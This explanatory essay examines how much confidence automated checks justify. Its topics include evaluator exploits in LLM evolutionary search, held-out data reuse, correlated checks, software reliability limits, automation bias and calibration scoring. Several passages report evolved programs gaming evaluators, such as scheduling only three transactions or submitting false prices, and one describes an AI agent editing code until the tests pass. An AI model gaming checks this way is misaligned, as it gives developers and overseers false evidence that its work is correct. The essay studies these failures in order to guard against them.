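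*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports that evolved programs exploited the evaluator in one of five tasks. The programs had to schedule 300 database transactions so that they finished as quickly as possible. The highest-scoring program scheduled only three, and the evaluator gave it about five times the best score from independent sampling, in which a model writes each program without seeing earlier ones. In the worst run, the 69 highest-ranked programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same false score. When the researchers counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, evolution's fivefold advantage shrank to 2%.

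A false-pass rate measured on ordinary programs before the search is therefore weak evidence about the programs the search produces. An AI agent that edits its code until the tests pass is an extreme case. Every program it submits has passed, including the wrong ones, so *e* is effectively 1 and the formula gives *q* again. The developer learns nothing from the pass about what share of the agent's finished work is correct, though that share may still be high if the agent is good.

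Independent sampling avoids part of this problem, because the programs do not inherit exploits from one another. Oved and colleagues report that at equal computing cost, and with the exploits they found removed, evolution beat sampling by no more than 5% in 12 of 15 comparisons. Evolution won by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on a geometry problem whose evaluator validates the output. They caution that their method of comparison favoured sampling, and they used one model for all 15 comparisons. Even so, a developer with a weak evaluator should consider whether a small gain is worth using a search that spreads exploits.

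### Why the best score is too high

The best of many noisy scores tends to overstate quality, even when no candidate has exploited the evaluator. Suppose 1,000 schedulers each save 50 machine-hours a day on average, and a short test measures each one with a random error whose standard deviation is 2 hours. The highest score will be about 56.5 hours on average, but the scheduler that earned it will still average 50 on new data.

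Usually the candidates do differ. If their true savings have a standard deviation of 1 hour around the same average, the best score will be about 57.2, while the winner's true saving will average about 51.4. The winner is better than the average scheduler, but luck accounts for four-fifths of its measured lead.

Testing each scheduler 16 times and averaging the results cuts the error to half an hour. The best score falls to about 53.6, but the winner's true saving rises to about 52.9. A developer who can't run that many tests can at least retest the winner on fresh data and report that result, as Kramár and colleagues did with their evolved probes.

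### Held-out tests wear out

A held-out test stops being fresh once the developer has changed the program in response to its result. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes this effect in machine-learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit models for scoring on the same hidden data. Public leaderboard scores can keep rising while the models' real performance stays the same.

In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues measured how large the error can get. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random yes-or-no label unrelated to them, so no method could predict the label of a new record more than 50% of the time. They used half the records to find numbers that seemed to predict the label, and the other half as held-out data to check them. They kept only the numbers that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves,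 then combined up to 500 of them in one classifier.

The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out data. Each number it used was selected because it happened to match the held-out labels slightly better than chance, and the classifier added up hundreds of these coincidences. On new records, its accuracy was 50%.

Deciding in advance what to test avoids the problem. With 2,119 random examples, a developer can estimate the accuracy of 1,000 programs to within 5 percentage points and be 95% sure that every estimate is that close. A million programs would need only 3,501 examples. But these figures hold only if the developer chooses all the programs before seeing any results. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of questions a data set can support grows exponentially with its size if the questions are fixed in advance, but only in proportion to its size if each question depends on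 earlier answers.

Dwork and colleagues offer a way to reuse held-out data safely for longer. A program stands between the developer and the data and works as follows:

1. It compares the candidate's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data.
2. If the two are close, it reports only the training score, so the developer learns almost nothing about the held-out data.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-out score with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
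4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Hardt explains that the number of safe uses then grows roughly with the square of the number of held-out examples. In the experiment with random labels, this method prevented the false 63%. The experiment used looser thresholds than the mathematical guarantee requires, so the result is encouraging but not fully covered by the guarantee.

Detailed feedback from a held-out check weakens the guarantee that a pass provides. Suppose the check has a one-in-a-million chance of accepting any particular wrong program. If a developer has received ten yes-or-no answers from it, those answers could have led to at most 2^10, or 1,024, different final programs. The chance of ending up with a wrong program that passes is therefore at most about one in 1,000. After 20 answers, the calculated limit exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. But if the check returns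 only "rejected" each time and the developer stops at the first pass, 20 attempts can involve only 20 programs, and the limit is 20 in a million. A held-out check should therefore not reveal which tests failed.

### Combining several checks

Multiplying the error rates of two checks is valid only if the checks make their errors independently. If they do, and each passes 1% of wrong artefacts, only one wrong artefact in 10,000 passes both. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did not make their errors independently.

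Suppose one wrong artefact in 1,000 has a flaw that every check misses, perhaps because the checks all use the same faulty specification. Suppose also that each check independently passes 1% of the other wrong artefacts. With *n* checks, the combined false-pass rate is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01^*n*.

| Number of checks | If all errors were independent | With the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.10% |
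| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |
| 10 | 10^−18 % | 0.1000% |

The rate cannot fall below 0.1%, however many checks the developer adds. With *q* at 0.0001, three independent checks would make a passing artefact 99% likely to be correct. With the shared flaw, that probability is 9%, and a hundred more checks of the same kind would leave it at 9%.

The next check should cover the largest remaining risk. Suppose a formal statement has a 1% chance of being easier than the intended theorem, and the kernel has a 0.1% chance of having accepted an invalid proof. The total risk is about 1.1%. Checking the proof with a second kernel whose bugs are unrelated to the first's lowers the total to about 1.0%. If another specialist reads the statement instead and catches 80% of such mistakes, the total falls to about 0.3%.

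Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* claims that the Riemann proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs at once. But the formal statement could also fail to express the Riemann hypothesis, and none of those programs check for that. The risk is small here, because experts had examined Mathlib's version of the statement for years. For a theorem about newly defined objects, it could be the main risk.

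Checks are more likely to fail independently if they work in different ways. Hindustan Times makes this point about language models, which are statistical, and Lean's checker, which applies fixed rules literally.

Repeating the same check adds much less confidence. In another task that Oved and colleagues studied, programs planned how to send data cheaply between computers. The simulator calculated the cost from prices in the submitted plan instead of the real network's prices, so a program could lower its calculated cost by submitting false prices. Running the simulator again gave the same wrong cost. The researchers found the exploit only by comparing the submitted network with the original.

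Dependent failures can look independent even in a very long test. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives an example of two versions of a program that would fail together about once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent, but actually do so once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would have about a 92% chance of producing no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

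### One failure in a billion hours

Butler and Finelli wrote about software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors, where the target can be as strict as one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testing alone can show with 95% confidence that software meets that target only if it runs for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

Running many copies at once shortens the wait. For a target ten times as strict, Butler and Finelli calculate that a single system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and that 10,000 copies running together would still average 114 years. They note that testers of such expensive systems can rarely afford more than ten copies. Simulation is cheaper today, and a million simulated copies could complete 3 billion hours in about four months. But the claim would then depend on the simulator reproducing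 the rare conditions in which the real system fails.

In-service experience accumulates slowly too. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 100 years to reach 3 billion hours. Strictly, any change to the software restarts the count.

Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from bugs already fixed, using data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after one repair to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would reach their target after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third bug would take about 340,000 years of running the program. This figure matches the earlier one only by coincidence.

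In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini conclude that if someone knows nothing about a program's failure rate at the start and treats all rates as equally plausible, *T* hours without failure give only a 50% chance of another *T* hours without failure. A year without failure is therefore poor evidence about the next thousand years. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that people can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

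One response is to use proof, which covers rare inputs as well as common ones. A proof that a flight controller never divides by zero is stronger evidence for that property than any feasible number of tests. But someone still has to estimate the chance that the specification is wrong or that the hardware violates the proof's assumptions. Butler and Finelli say that experiments can't show whether formal verification or several redundant versions would work better at this level of reliability.

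Engineers can also use evidence from before the tests, such as a proof, a simple design or the team's record on earlier systems. *Conservative Bayesian inference* lets them combine this evidence with test results while assuming as little as possible. Suppose they can justify 90% confidence that a program contains no faults that could ever make it fail. For the other 10%, they use whichever failure rate gives the worst result. That rate is moderate, because a program with a very high rate would probably have failed during testing, and one with a very low rate would probably survive the period they care about.

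After *T* hours without failure, the chance of failure in the next *T* hours is at most 2.6%, compared with 50% for someone who started with no information. The chance of failure in the next hour is at most about 0.039/*T*, so getting it below one in a billion would take 39 million hours without failure, or about 4,500 years. If the engineers could justify 99.99% confidence before testing, about 37,000 hours would be enough, or just over four years.

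The calculation removes the need for an impossible test, but engineers must then justify the 99.99%, which is difficult. The faults found around formally verified compilers and distributed systems show that such confidence can easily be too high. Still, the method makes the assumption visible, so other engineers can dispute it.

The limits on testing do not apply equally to all critical software. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, but that this is unlikely to be practical in every case. In Butler and Finelli's figures, the testing time needed depends on how often a system receives inputs. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing to meet their target, while one that receives a single input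 a day would need 1.3 years.

### How people use automated checks

The calculations assume that people give a verdict its proper weight. Experiments show errors in both directions.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Some students also followed wrong advice from the aid when reliable instruments contradicted it. A usually reliable check can therefore make people worse at catching the errors it misses.

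People can also trust an automated system too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that participants were less willing to rely on a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. After a few false alarms from overly strict tests, programmers may similarly start ignoring failures, including ones that reveal real faults.

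In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts tended to write more secure code.

*Lost at C* (2023), by Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, found a much smaller effect. Among 58 students writing a program in C, those with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without one. The two experiments set different tasks, and both used models that are now several years old. Together they provide stronger evidence that people misjudge AI-written code than that such code is usually less secure.

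How much people over-rely on an AI also depends on the effort it takes to check its answers. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked participants to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Across five studies with 731 participants, over-reliance depended on how hard the task and the explanation were, and on how much participants could earn. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the answer easier to check. This suggests that a short certificate or a readable formal statement will help more than a long commentary that takes as much effort to read as the code.

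A company can measure reliance in its own reviews by mixing in changes it already knows to be good or bad. Over-reliance is the share of bad changes that reviewers approve after a green check mark, and under-reliance is the share of good changes that they reject after a false alarm. The company needs both figures, because a reviewer who approves everything would show no under-reliance.

### Scoring confidence against later corrections

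Stated confidence is calibrated if claims made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. This can be checked only if the confidence is stated as a number. A claim that a proof has "a high chance" of being correct can't be scored, because nobody knows what result would contradict it.

The *Brier score* is a standard measure of how accurate stated probabilities are. Each artefact counts as 1 if it proved correct and 0 if it proved wrong. The score is the average squared difference between these values and the probabilities that reviewers gave for the artefacts being correct, so lower is better. Reviewers get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

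Suppose three reviewers assess the same ten programs, and nine prove correct.

| Stated probabilities | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.090 |
| 99% for all ten | 0.098 |
| 99% for the nine correct programs, 20% for the wrong one | 0.004 |

The reviewer who said 90% every time was perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell good programs from bad. The one who identified the wrong program was far more useful, and she got a better score for it. Ten programs are too few to compare real reviewers, since one unlucky result could reverse the ranking.

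The score is only as good as the records behind it, which should include:

- the exact version of the artefact and of its specification
- the stated probability, with a date before the outcome was known
- the checks that people ran, which of them the search had used, and how many candidates it tried
- every later correction, how serious the error was and how somebody found it
- how much effort people put into looking for errors

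An artefact that nobody has used or examined will have no corrections, so counting uncorrected artefacts as correct rewards overconfidence. It is better to choose some artefacts at random and examine them thoroughly, as *Formal Conjectures* did in its audit.

Corrections can arrive long after a release. A reviewer could therefore estimate the probability that each result will survive a year of expert scrutiny, and those estimates could be scored when the year is over.

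Track records can test ordinary levels of confidence but not extreme ones. If 300 artefacts in a row prove correct, the rule of three supports about 99% confidence. Supporting 99.9999% would take about 3 million. Confidence that high has to rest on an argument about how the checks work, and the record of later corrections can refute it but not confirm it.

### A heuristic, a port and a proof

How confident we need to be in an artefact before using it depends on what happens if it is wrong. If using it gains *G* when it is right and loses *L* when it is wrong, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss when the probability that it is right is above *L*/(*G* + *L*).

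| | Evolved scheduling rule | Bun's translation into Rust | Formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Score on recorded jobs; held-out jobs; invariants, such as every job being scheduled | Old test suite; compiler; AI review; fuzzing; months of use | Several proof checkers, some with correctness proofs; a statement that experts had vetted |
| Weakest link | The simulator, and whether future jobs resemble past ones | Behaviour that no test covers | The statement and its definitions; assumptions shared by all the checkers |
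| Justified use | A limited trial with automatic reversal | General use with staged releases and a way back to the old version | Relying on the theorem in other work |

Suppose a scheduling rule would save $10,000 in its first month if it works. If it doesn't, monitoring will switch back to the old rule after an hour, at a cost of $500. A trial is worth running if the chance of success is above 500/10,500, or about 5%, so even the 9% from the weak check in the first example would justify it. The trial also produces better evidence than the simulator, since it measures real jobs. If the same rule could delete customers' data before anyone noticed, *L* would be far higher and 9% would be far too low.

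A user of the port should ask how often its remaining faults will occur and how much damage they could do, rather than how likely it is that every line is right. If one line in 100,000 on average contains an undetected fault, a million lines will contain about ten, and the chance of none is less than one in 20,000. Sumner knew of 19 regressions by July, or one for every 53,000 merged lines. A web developer who can return to the old version has good reason to use the port, but months of use and a suite of hand-picked tests would not justify putting it in control of an aircraft.

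The Riemann proof cannot tolerate even occasional faults, but the checkers examined every step and experts had vetted the statement, so using the theorem in other proofs is justified. A new AI-written theorem would not justify the same confidence if only its author had read the definitions, even if the same checkers accepted it.

The best use of an extra day of checking depends on what is being checked. For the scheduling rule, it is measuring the results on real jobs. For the port, it is running more existing projects on both versions and investigating every difference. For a new theorem that several kernels have accepted, it is giving the formal statement to a specialist who did not help write it.
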